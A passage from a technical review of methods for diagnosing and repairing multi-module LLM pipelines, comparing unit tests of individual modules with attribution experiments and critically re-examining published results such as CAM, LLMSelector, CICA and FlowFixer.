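The tests covered 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, using 200 problems for each combination of model, pipeline and benchmark. The problems came from MATH-500 and from GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. The largest tax in the main tests was 40.5 points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500 with a four-stage pipeline, where the strict version solved 15.0% of the problems and the full version solved 55.5%. Of the 20 models that ran this pipeline at the standard length limit, 17 had a clearly positive tax on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard.

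The first stage of the pipeline has to list the question and the quantities in the problem. Suppose the problem is to find the area of a rectangle that is 3 cm longer than it is wide and has a perimeter of 26 cm. A list with "3 cm", "perimeter 26 cm" and "find the area" follows the instruction, so it would pass a unit test based on that instruction. But the next stage can't work out the area, because the list omits the fact that 3 cm is the difference between the sides.

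In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues kept the model and the other stages the same but added one sentence to the instructions for the stage that writes the list, telling it to also include "every relationship stated between them". This lowered the tax for all nine models they tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, it fell from 36.5 points to 7.0.

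The full version also gives each stage a longer input, which might itself improve accuracy. A placebo on GSM-Hard tested this. It kept the original problem's layout and word count but replaced all the words, or all but one, with blanks. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem, yet accuracy changed by only −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points for the three models tested. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit on GSM-Hard. There was no placebo on MATH-500, where the largest tax occurred.

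The tax probably includes the effects of errors as well as omissions. Bu and colleagues didn't insert any errors, but a stage may have made its own, such as miscopying a number, and a later stage that sees the original problem can correct them. The researchers don't report unit tests for the individual stages, so we can't tell how much of the tax came from outputs that would have passed. The effect of the added sentence suggests that omissions were a large part of the tax, at least when a stage wrote a list.

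They also measured how much it helped to show the problem to just one stage:

STAGE_TAX(i) = accuracy(only stage i sees the problem) − accuracy(strict)

The researchers intervened on one module's input in a pipeline that loses information between its second and third stages. Showing the problem to the third stage worked better than showing it to the second for all seven models on both benchmarks, even though everything later depends on the second stage. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing it to the third stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, nearly as much as showing it to every stage (25.0 points). Showing it to the second stage lowered accuracy on MATH-500 for all seven models, by 0.5 to 7.0 points (2.5 for gemma-3-12B). A likely reason is that the second stage still had to condense its information into the same kind of list.

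Bu and colleagues recommend measuring each stage directly, having rejected their rule for predicting from the instructions which stage will lose accuracy. Under the rule, a stage loses accuracy if it receives a condensed message and may output only the expressions to compute, but not if it may reason step by step. Before running two new pipelines, they wrote down the rule's predictions and how they would judge them. One of these pipelines contained two equally condensed messages, one for each type of stage. For all four models tested, the loss was larger at the stage that could reason. For gemma-3-12B, it was 46.0 points there and 9.0 at the other stage. Of the four predictions that were meant to decide whether the rule was better than a simpler one, three failed and the fourth couldn't be scored.

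Their other findings apply mainly to small models solving mathematics problems. The tax persisted in a newer model, gemma-4-12B, which lost 37.0 points on MATH-500. The tax was smaller in all four comparisons on the only other type of task they could measure reliably, but those comparisons covered only two models. For many of these problems, a single call may also work better than any pipeline. A single call to gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the MATH-500 problems, far more than the four-stage version that saw the original problem at every stage.

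### Do better search results lead to better answers?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) offers a simpler test of whether a module's score predicts the final result. A retriever searches for passages relevant to a question, and a generator uses them to answer it. Developers usually test the retriever by checking whether its passages match those that people have labelled as relevant.

In *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) compared such scores with the quality of the final answers on five sets of tasks. The correlation was weak, with Kendall's τ between 0.01 and 0.22 depending on the tasks, the retriever and the scoring formula. Using an LLM's relevance labels for each passage did no better, with τ between −0.04 and 0.19.

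The researchers proposed a different label, called eRAG. They gave the generator one passage at a time and scored its answer:

label(d) = score of the answer when the generator sees only passage d

With these labels, Kendall's τ rose to between 0.30 and 0.64. The method resembles attribution more than a unit test, because it runs the next module to test whether a passage is useful. It can still mislabel passages that help only in combination, and the correlation fell as the number of retrieved passages grew.

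The weak result for human labels is partly due to how coarse they were. The original labels identified whole documents, and Salemi and Zamani counted every passage of up to 100 words from a relevant document as relevant. Many of those passages presumably didn't contain the answer. The generator was T5-small, which has only 60 million parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

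Newer studies suggest that the choice of label matters a lot. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) used 2,724 questions and varied only which passages the generator, Qwen2.5-7B, received and in what order. A standard retrieval score did not reliably predict answer quality, especially when the generator received five passages instead of one. By contrast, *Beyond Relevance* (2026) found that retrieval scores did reliably predict answer quality when they counted "nuggets", the individual facts that a good answer should contain. The relationship was strongest when retrieval and the final output were scored on the same things, and could be weaker in pipelines that are complex or search repeatedly.

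However, a high correlation doesn't prove that a score measures the retriever's work. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), a score called claim recall had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with people's ratings of the final answers. The researchers considered this too high to result only from how well it measures passage relevance. Claim recall checks how many facts from a reference answer appear in the retrieved text, so it may be high for questions that are easy to answer anyway.

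Sometimes the retriever has little influence on the result, whatever its score when tested alone. Rudd and colleagues point out that a faulty retriever may go unnoticed because the generator learned the answer in training. Rerunning the pipeline without the retrieved passages would reveal this, because the answer would stay the same. They also note that removing a component is a poor way to judge its quality when its effects depend on later components.

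### Testing modules inside the running pipeline

Each module can also be checked while the whole pipeline runs. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) does this for systems made of several neural networks. Its main example is a system that analyses images from a railway vehicle. A detector finds objects such as speed signs and signals, then passes some of them to classifiers that identify, for example, the speed limit on a sign.

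The method doesn't need reference outputs. It runs the system on an image and then on a slightly changed version, for example one with fog added. Each module has a rule for what should stay the same. The detector should place the objects it still finds in almost the same positions and give them the same labels, and a classifier should return the same answer. For an LLM pipeline, one could similarly reword a request without changing its meaning and check that the planner's R still describes the same task.

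For each module i, Chowdhury and D'Souza calculate a failure contribution:

FCᵢ = (failed tests in which module i broke its rule) / (all failed tests)

They then divide each score by the sum of all the scores, so that the results add up to 1.

These tests use the inputs that modules receive in the pipeline, which is an advantage over isolated tests. But the formula counts a test as failed if any module broke its rule, even if the final output was correct. The scores therefore measure how often modules are inconsistent, not how often they make the pipeline fail. A module that gives the same wrong answer for both images also passes, because its output is compared only with its own earlier output.

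The procedure can also attribute an error to the wrong module. If fog keeps the detector from finding a speed sign, the speed-sign classifier never runs, and the procedure counts that as a deviation by the classifier. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the scores show correlation, not causation. To separate the effects of the two modules, a researcher could give the classifier the sign from the original image and see whether the error disappears.

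The published evidence is also limited. The researchers checked the method by estimating the accuracy of three image classifiers, and came within two points of the true values. But those classifiers didn't use one another's outputs, so the check couldn't show whether the method traces an error from one module to the next. In the railway example, the published scores for snow add up to only 0.38, although by the method's definition they must add up to 1.

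### What unit tests do better

Unit tests take much less computation than attribution. The 246 items in the earlier example take 246 calls to one module. CAM's search may use 100 runs of the entire pipeline for a single programming problem, and each run involves several calls. The difference can be even larger for coding agents. *Position* (2026), which argues for more tests of individual components, notes that one run on a benchmark task can take hours. A developer can repeat unit tests after every change to a prompt, and because the inputs stay the same, an earlier module can't have caused a lower score.

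Unit tests also give more detail about an error. An attribution experiment may show that a plan caused the failure, but not what was wrong with the plan. The unit tests in *Embodied Agent Interface*, for instance, distinguish between a missing step, an unnecessary step and steps in the wrong order. A developer who knows that a model's plans often omit opening the fridge before taking something out can add an instruction about it.

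Unit tests can also reveal faults that haven't caused a failure. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a company's business plan includes single sign-on. The retrieved passage mentions only shared workspaces and priority support, but the model answers yes from its own knowledge. If that answer is right, the run succeeds and there is no failure to investigate. A unit test that checks whether the passage supports the answer can still detect the problem before a change to the company's plans could make the answer wrong.

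Changing one output at a time can also miss faults that unit tests find easily. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a two-module pipeline. The first module finds a task in a table with 200 entries, and the second solves it. Each task has the form "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right task but had trouble comparing the decimals. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the tasks correctly but often picked the wrong one.

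Suppose a pipeline uses Gemini to find the task and Claude to solve it. On a question where both make their typical mistake, replacing only one of them doesn't produce the right answer, just as correcting R alone doesn't help in the run where R, L and D are all wrong. A search that made one improvement at a time got stuck for this reason and reached a low accuracy. Separate scores for the two modules show immediately that each needs a different model. With Claude finding the task and Gemini solving it, the pipeline answered every question correctly.

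Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a method called LLMSelector, which goes through the modules in turn and gives each one the model that performs best in that position. They report improvements of 5 to 70% over using the same model everywhere. In theory, choosing the best model for each module gives the best pipeline if improving one module never harms the pipeline, the ranking of models for one module doesn't depend on the models in the others, and a better model in one position doesn't make another module worse. They acknowledge that the conditions on individual modules don't always hold, and GPT-4o's two matching errors in the household benchmark show how a correct output can do harm.

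The results support the use of module scores, but not of isolated tests alone. LLMSelector's scores come from an LLM that sees the correct final answer and what every module received and wrote. In its general form, the method also adds part of the pipeline's own result to each module's score:

score of module j = LLM's rating of module j + γ × end-to-end correctness

where γ sets how much the final result counts. In the table experiment γ was zero, so there the LLM's ratings were enough. For a pipeline with less clearly separated jobs, including the final result offers some protection against choosing a module that scores well but doesn't help the others.

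### Choosing and combining the methods

Unit tests are often enough when the test inputs resemble those in real runs, a module has only one correct output, and the next module can't succeed without it, as in finding the right task in a table. Attribution is more useful when several outputs would be acceptable, when later modules can recover from errors, or when a run fails although every module has passed its tests. It is also more direct when a developer needs to explain one important failure and has no reference outputs.

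For a pipeline in regular use, a developer can combine them in the following order.

1. Test each module with reference inputs, then with inputs recorded from real runs. A large drop in the second test points to a problem with what the module receives.
2. Give the pipeline a reference output for its first module and run the rest, then do the same for the first two modules, and so on. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents solve business planning problems, allows this kind of partial run.
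3. In failed runs, correct the outputs that failed their unit tests first, and compare the results with placebo reruns. If no single correction helps, try correcting several outputs together.
4. If every output passed its test, show the original request to one module at a time. An improvement suggests that an earlier message left something out.
5. Add each confirmed cause to the unit tests, including any information that the next module turned out to need.

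The second step can be misleading if the reference outputs are more detailed than anything the modules would write, or if later modules have adapted to the usual errors of earlier ones. Also testing with a module's own best outputs would help detect this.

Developers can add checks that outputs agree with one another. *Opti-Agent-Bench* scores four outputs (a problem analysis, a mathematical model, a program and a report) and has three further measures of whether they are consistent. Such a check could find that the program leaves out a budget limit in the mathematical model, even if the program runs without errors. Lyu and colleagues recommend this kind of check for code-writing pipelines.

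Consistency and correctness need separate checks. GPT-4o's definitions of plugging in and switching on were both wrong but worked together, so they would fail unit tests but rightly pass a consistency check. Outputs can also be consistent and still be wrong, like the plan with Java and a HashMap. Developers should therefore compare each important output with both the original request and the other outputs, and run the pipeline when the two checks give different results.

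## Using an attribution to repair or trim a pipeline

A developer who knows which features matter most can improve those first, remove the ones that matter least, or give the important jobs to a better model. Lyu and colleagues tried all three using CAM's rankings, with mostly favourable results. But Yoon and Kim found that correcting the module assigned the most blame could make a pipeline worse.

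### Improving the top-ranked features

Lyu and colleagues sampled 18 failed MetaGPT runs from each of their 12 combinations of model and benchmark, or 216 in all. In each run they improved three features by hand and reran the rest. When they chose the three features with the highest CAM scores, 73.6% of the runs passed. They also tried three random features, the three that the pipeline writes first, and the three longest. These rules repaired between 27.8% and 39.4%. (In an earlier version of the paper, with 180 failures, the figures were 73.3% for the top-ranked features, 41.1% for the longest, 37.2% for the earliest and 27.2% for random ones.)

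CAM's scores come from breaking successful runs, so it wasn't obvious that they would help repair failed ones. Runs that would have recovered anyway can't explain the difference, because they also count towards the 27.8% for random features.

The manual work may explain part of this result. A person worked out what the problem required, judged how clear and complete each chosen feature was, and then added detailed interpretations and explanations. The feature didn't have to contain an error, and the person may have added part of the solution, as in the earlier hand corrections. A person can explain a whole algorithm under "implementation approach" but can add very little help to a list of output files. The problem statement, the data structures and the implementation approach usually lead CAM's ranking, so the 73.6% may partly measure how much of a solution a field can hold. A researcher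 could check this by having the pipeline's own model rewrite the chosen fields, which would limit the additions to what a module could have produced.

The ranking still looks like a good way to save effort. Lyu and colleagues examined a sample of 100 failures output by output, and correcting whatever was wrong rescued 78 of them. Improving three features from a fixed list did nearly as well, although the two samples differ.

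### Removing the lowest-ranked features

To save tokens, Lyu and colleagues removed the two, four, six or eight features with the lowest scores. The table shows changes relative to the full pipeline, averaged over the three models.

| Features removed | Intermediate tokens saved | HumanEval-ET | MBPP-ET | CoderEval | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | +1.1% | +2.5% | +1.6% | −4.9% |
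| 4 | 21% | −0.7% | +0.7% | +5.2% | −14.8% |
| 6 | 40% | −0.2% | −0.2% | −3.2% | −23.9% |
| 8 | 55% | −6.0% | −6.8% | −14.9% | −42.4% |

Lyu and colleagues recommend removing two to four features, which saved up to 33.6% of the tokens. On three benchmarks, the pass rate fell only slightly on average and sometimes rose. On CodeContest, removing four features lowered the pass rate by 9 to 18%, depending on the model. This fits their finding that importance is spread more evenly across features on hard problems, leaving fewer that the pipeline can do without.

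The relative changes on CodeContest look large because the pipeline originally solved only about 11% of the problems. A 42% loss there is less than five percentage points. Some of the gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. The largest gain on HumanEval-ET, a relative 5.1% with GPT-4o-mini, is about six of 164 problems.

The experiment shows that MetaGPT can do without some of its fields, but not that CAM is a good way to find them, because Lyu and colleagues didn't test removing the same number of features chosen by another rule. A ranking can also mislead when features can substitute for each other, as L and D can in the running example. Both have low scores, but removing both is riskier than removing either one.

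Liu found larger gains from trimming whole components. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten random seeds. Liu also reports that the best smaller combination matched or beat the full agent in every setting. This is weaker evidence, because the best of many combinations will often beat the full set by luck. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all combinations scored about the same, so trimming would only save tokens.

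### Giving one stage to another model

CAM's rankings suggested that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 writes better designs than GPT-4o-mini, so Lyu and colleagues used it for the design stage and kept GPT-4o-mini for every other stage.

| Models | HumanEval-ET | MBPP-ET | CodeContest | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini throughout | 72.8% | 56.5% | 10.9% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek throughout | 69.3% | 54.4% | 10.3% | 33.3% |
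| DeepSeek for design only | 73.8% | 55.2% | 11.7% | 36.8% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 7.3% is the relative change on CodeContest, from 10.9% to 11.7%. That test set has 165 problems, so the gain is about one more solved problem.

DeepSeek improved the pipeline on every benchmark except MBPP-ET, even though it did worse than GPT-4o-mini when it ran every stage. But there is little evidence that importance scores can guide such choices. Yang and colleagues conclude that combining modules with high Shapley values reliably improves performance, yet their mixed agent for mathematics did worse than a single model.

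### When correcting the blamed module does harm

Lyu and colleagues' manual improvements each fixed one run. A developer usually wants to change a module in a way that improves all later runs, and Yoon and Kim tried to do this with their four-module customer-service pipeline. Their method, CICA (Causal Intervention-based Analysis), uses retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, and covers only the agent's first action in each task.

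CICA measures failure with an index F. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each module's output with an oracle output from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gives it a severity between 0 and 0.99. The index adds up a penalty for each module:

F = −Σᵢ log(1 − sevᵢ)

A lower F is better. A severity of 0.5 adds 0.69 to F and a severity of 0.95 adds 3.0, so one very bad output can outweigh several mediocre ones.

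To find the module with the most influence, Yoon and Kim replaced one output at a time with the oracle output, reran the later modules and measured how far F fell:

ΔFᵢ = F(original run) − F(do(Mᵢ = oracle output))

They also ran a freeze-or-refresh comparison, which measures what a module does with better input. Both runs replace the earlier modules' outputs with oracle outputs. In the refresh run, the tested module writes a new output from this cleaner input. In the freeze run, it keeps its original output. The later modules run again in both runs. The table shows the averages for gpt-4o-mini on 500 diagnosis tasks.

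| Module | Fall in F with an oracle output | F after refresh minus F after freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | 0.357 | – |
| Planner | 0.817 | −0.693 |
| Router | 1.018 | −1.014 |
| Response generator | 0.589 | −0.589 |

The router ranked first. It also did so with two other models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32b, and on airline tasks.

Yoon and Kim then tried to repair the modules. They added five examples to one module's prompt, each with an input, the module's wrong output and the oracle output. The examples came from the diagnosis tasks with the highest severity for that module. Yoon and Kim tested the changed pipelines on separate tasks.

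| Change | gpt-4o-mini (111 tasks) | Llama 4 Scout (111 tasks) | Qwen3-32b (49 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F without changes | 3.687 | 3.601 | 3.533 |
| Examples for the query rewriter | −0.191 | −0.402 | −0.659 |
| Examples for the planner | −0.043 | −0.053 | – |
| Examples for the router | +0.243 | −0.013 | +0.683 |
| Examples for the response generator | −0.024 | −0.094 | – |
| Oracle output at the router | −2.007 | −1.795 | – |

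With gpt-4o-mini, adding the examples to the router, the module with the most blame, made the pipeline worse, while adding them to the query rewriter, the module with the least, made it better. Having GPT-5 rewrite the router's instructions changed F by only −0.014, and switching the router to the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro also made almost no difference. Replacing the router's output with an oracle output helped far more than any of these repairs.

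Yoon and Kim corrected their main results for multiple comparisons. The harm at the router (p = 0.036) and the contrast between router and query rewriter (p = 0.008) remained significant, but the improvement from the query rewriter didn't (p = 0.086). That last value looks too high. They used Holm's method, which for four comparisons multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three, and so on, leaving the largest unchanged. The query rewriter's p-value was the largest, at 0.043, which would just count as significant, so its improvement is a borderline result.

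### How much follows from the definition of F

The judge compares each output with the oracle output for the same module. When a researcher inserts that oracle output, the module's own penalty should drop to about zero, whatever happens later in the pipeline. The measured effect therefore has two parts:

ΔFᵢ = module i's own penalty + the fall in the later modules' penalties

Only the second part shows that a module influences the rest of the pipeline. Yoon and Kim don't report the parts separately, but their averages give a good estimate of the split. On the retail tasks, the four modules' own penalties add up to F, which averaged 2.45, and the four effects add up to 2.78. So about 88% of the total follows from how they defined F, leaving only 0.33 for net improvements in later modules. The same calculation for the airline tasks gives 90%.

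The router therefore ranks first mostly because the judge rated its outputs so badly. The response generator's whole effect of 0.589 is its own penalty, because no module comes after it.

The freeze-or-refresh result for that module also has a magnitude of exactly 0.589. The two numbers should differ, because one experiment inserts an oracle reply and the other has gpt-4o-mini write a new one. Either the judge rated the new replies as highly as the oracle's on average, or the refresh run inserted the oracle reply too. For the router, the two numbers are 1.018 and 1.014, so the second experiment adds little to the first.

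This problem affects the repair results less, since adding examples doesn't set any penalty to zero. They can also be checked without a judge, by counting how often the router named the same tool as the oracle. For gpt-4o-mini, the two matched in 42 of the 111 tasks without changes, in 49 with examples for the query rewriter, and in 37 with examples for the router. (Elsewhere the paper reports that the rewriter's examples changed the tool in only 5.4% of tasks, or six, which can't produce a gain of seven.) For Qwen3-32b, examples for the router lowered the number of matches from 22 to 12 of 49.

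So the harm at the router is probably real, although small for gpt-4o-mini. F was about 2.81 higher in runs with the wrong tool than in the others. Seven more correct tools would therefore lower the average F by 7 × 2.81 / 111 = 0.18, nearly all of the improvement from the query rewriter. Five fewer would raise it by 0.13, about half of the harm at the router. With Qwen3-32b, however, examples for the query rewriter lowered F by 0.659 without changing the number of correct tools, so that improvement depends entirely on the judge.

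The judge is least reliable on the router, where its reliability matters most. Yoon and Kim had GPT-4o score 50 tasks again and measured agreement between the two judges with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.772 overall but only 0.128 for the router. They attribute the low value to a lack of variation, since both judges scored most router outputs at about 0.95. But a severity of 0.95 adds 3.0 to F, and the router's average effect on all 500 tasks was only 1.018, so those 50 tasks may not have been typical. The two judges agreed 80% of the time on whether a router output's severity was at least 0.5.

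A faulty judge can do more damage when a developer uses its scores to choose repairs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically revised an agent's prompt. Because of one wrong label, the judge treated a correct warning about missing tax clauses as a mistake. The program then removed the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

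### Have later modules adapted to earlier errors?

Yoon and Kim explain the harm with what they call a linguistic contract. In their view, later modules adapt to the typical output of earlier ones, including its mistakes. A correction at the router then gives the response generator input it can't handle, while the later modules can handle a change in the wording of the request.

They support this with the freeze-or-refresh comparison. They call a task a compensator if F is more than 0.05 lower after the refresh. At the router, 98.2% of tasks were compensators for gpt-4o-mini and 96.0% for Qwen3-32b, and both pipelines got worse when the router received examples. No tasks were compensators for Llama 4 Scout, and its pipeline didn't get worse.

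Three models are little evidence for such a pattern, and the measure doesn't quite fit the explanation. A lower F after the refresh means that the router produces better output when it receives better input. We can infer little from that about whether the response generator depends on the router's mistakes. The opposite result, where cleaner input leads to a worse outcome, would be a better sign of adaptation. It occurred in only 2 of 500 tasks at the router and 40 at the planner.

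Adaptation in the response generator also can't explain why the router named the wrong tool more often after receiving the examples, because the router names a tool before the response generator reads anything.

A simpler explanation is the choice of examples. All five for the router showed a wrong choice of tool, a mistake it had made in only 12 of 500 cases on the diagnosis tasks. These mistakes account for roughly 0.06 of the average F, so the examples addressed a small part of the problem that had ranked the router first. On the repair tasks, it chose the wrong tool in 69 of 111 cases. Examples from such a different set may have led it to switch tools in the wrong places.

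The router may also lack information it needs. Yoon and Kim report that the router often gave an item's name where the oracle used a catalogue number. If that number isn't in the customer's message, neither better instructions nor a stronger model can supply it. This would explain why neither made a difference while the oracle output helped so much.

The large benefit of the oracle output includes the removal of the router's own penalty, so it doesn't show whether the response generator has adapted. The replies could even have become worse while F fell. Reporting the response generator's severity separately for each repair would test for adaptation directly.

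### Earlier evidence from image captioning

Before LLM pipelines existed, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues described the same danger in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, which studies a system that writes captions for pictures. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in a picture, a language model turns the words into possible captions without access to the picture, and a reranker picks the best caption.

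In an experiment with 1,000 pictures, the researchers paid people online to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the system and had people rate the new captions. This let them estimate what a better component would achieve before anyone built it.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
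| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The three separate corrections raised the share by 18%, 3% and 27% in relative terms. The reranker was the best place to start, although the system's designers had expected it to be the detector. People rated only the final caption, so these gains don't include a component's own score, unlike the gains in F. The reranker's position still gives it an advantage, because a person who picks the best of ten captions nearly supplies the answer.

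Some corrections didn't help. When people corrected only the activities in the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. That difference could be chance, but individual captions did get worse. Nushi and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned a later component to suppress an earlier one's errors, which is the same idea as Yoon and Kim's contract, or that the later component may be unable to use the better input. The language model sometimes turned correct words into captions such as "A woman holding an office".

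Retraining can help tell these explanations apart. If a later model has only adapted to old errors, retraining it on the corrected output should remove the harm. *Fixes That Fail* shows that the harm can remain even after retraining. The later model may be too simple to use the better output, or have too few examples to learn from. The earlier model may also have improved at the wrong thing. For example, a model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to treat all dogs alike, which makes its output less useful for recognising breeds. A developer of an LLM pipeline could run a similar test by changing the router, revising the response generator's prompt to suit it, and comparing the results.

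### Errors that cancel out

A correction can also do harm when no part of the pipeline has adapted to another, as with GPT-4o's two errors that cancelled out in the household benchmark. Ye and Hu studied this in *From Outcomes to Components* (2026), using repairs that LLMs proposed for a damaged database. Each repair specifies which rows to change and how to change them. The researchers had damaged the database themselves, so they knew the correct answer for both parts and could replace either part with it.

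In 17 of 108 repairs, replacing the model's change with the correct one made the result worse. In all 17, the model had selected undamaged rows. Its change was too weak for the damaged rows, but the correct change was stronger and so did more harm to the undamaged ones.

In a second task, Ye and Hu had models repair data about traffic between pairs of places, and the models often missed some of the affected pairs. Keeping the model's change but applying it to the right pairs achieved 79.4% of the possible improvement, while adjusting the strength of the change on the model's own choice of pairs achieved only 43.7%. The proposed change was often good, but a score for the whole repair would not have shown this.

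### Testing the repair in the pipeline that will use it

Liao and Liang (2026) found in *Repairs for Whom?* that the best repair also depends on the model that runs the remaining steps. They collected possible replacements for single steps in 60 failed runs of the small model Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For each run, they selected one replacement using reruns with the same model and another using reruns with the larger Qwen2.5-14B. They then tested both with new reruns of the small model.

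Choosing a replacement using the small model's own reruns raised the small model's chance of success by 0.71 compared with choosing at random. The gain was 0.25 smaller when the larger model's reruns were used instead. Twenty reruns with the larger model worked no better than two with the small one. In one run, the best replacement for both models was going to the fridge, but at the first step for the small model and at step 20 for the larger one. The larger model could already succeed from the first step without a repair, so making one there didn't improve its chances.

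The loss was greater, at 0.55 to 0.60, when Liao and Liang used a version of the small model that they had trained further on successful repairs. A developer who updates the model in a pipeline should therefore test old repairs again. On a newer version of τ-bench, selecting with a different model lost only 0.03, but even the agent's own reruns improved on random choice by just 0.10.

These results favour using an attribution to decide which repairs to test. FlowFixer, presented in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), works in roughly this way. An LLM writes rules for what each module should do, such as keeping a travel plan within the user's budget. FlowFixer uses the broken rules to choose a suspect module and propose a change to the workflow. It rejects changes that conflict with other modules and runs the rest.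 It repaired 71.3% of failures on three commercial platforms, ahead of the best alternative by 11.9%. The comparison doesn't show how much the diagnosis contributed, because FlowFixer also uses a catalogue of known repairs and learns from earlier attempts.

FlowFixer assigns more suspicion to earlier modules because their errors can affect more of the workflow. But an earlier module isn't always the better place to make the repair. When a message leaves something out, for example, Bu and colleagues found it better to show the original problem to the stage that receives the message. A developer could therefore try the same kind of repair at the blamed module and at the modules just before and after it, then compare end-to-end correctness on new tasks.

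Such a comparison needs many tasks. With gpt-4o-mini, the examples for the query rewriter raised the share of correct tools from 37.8% to 44.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, a developer would need about 950 tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number if their results rarely differ.
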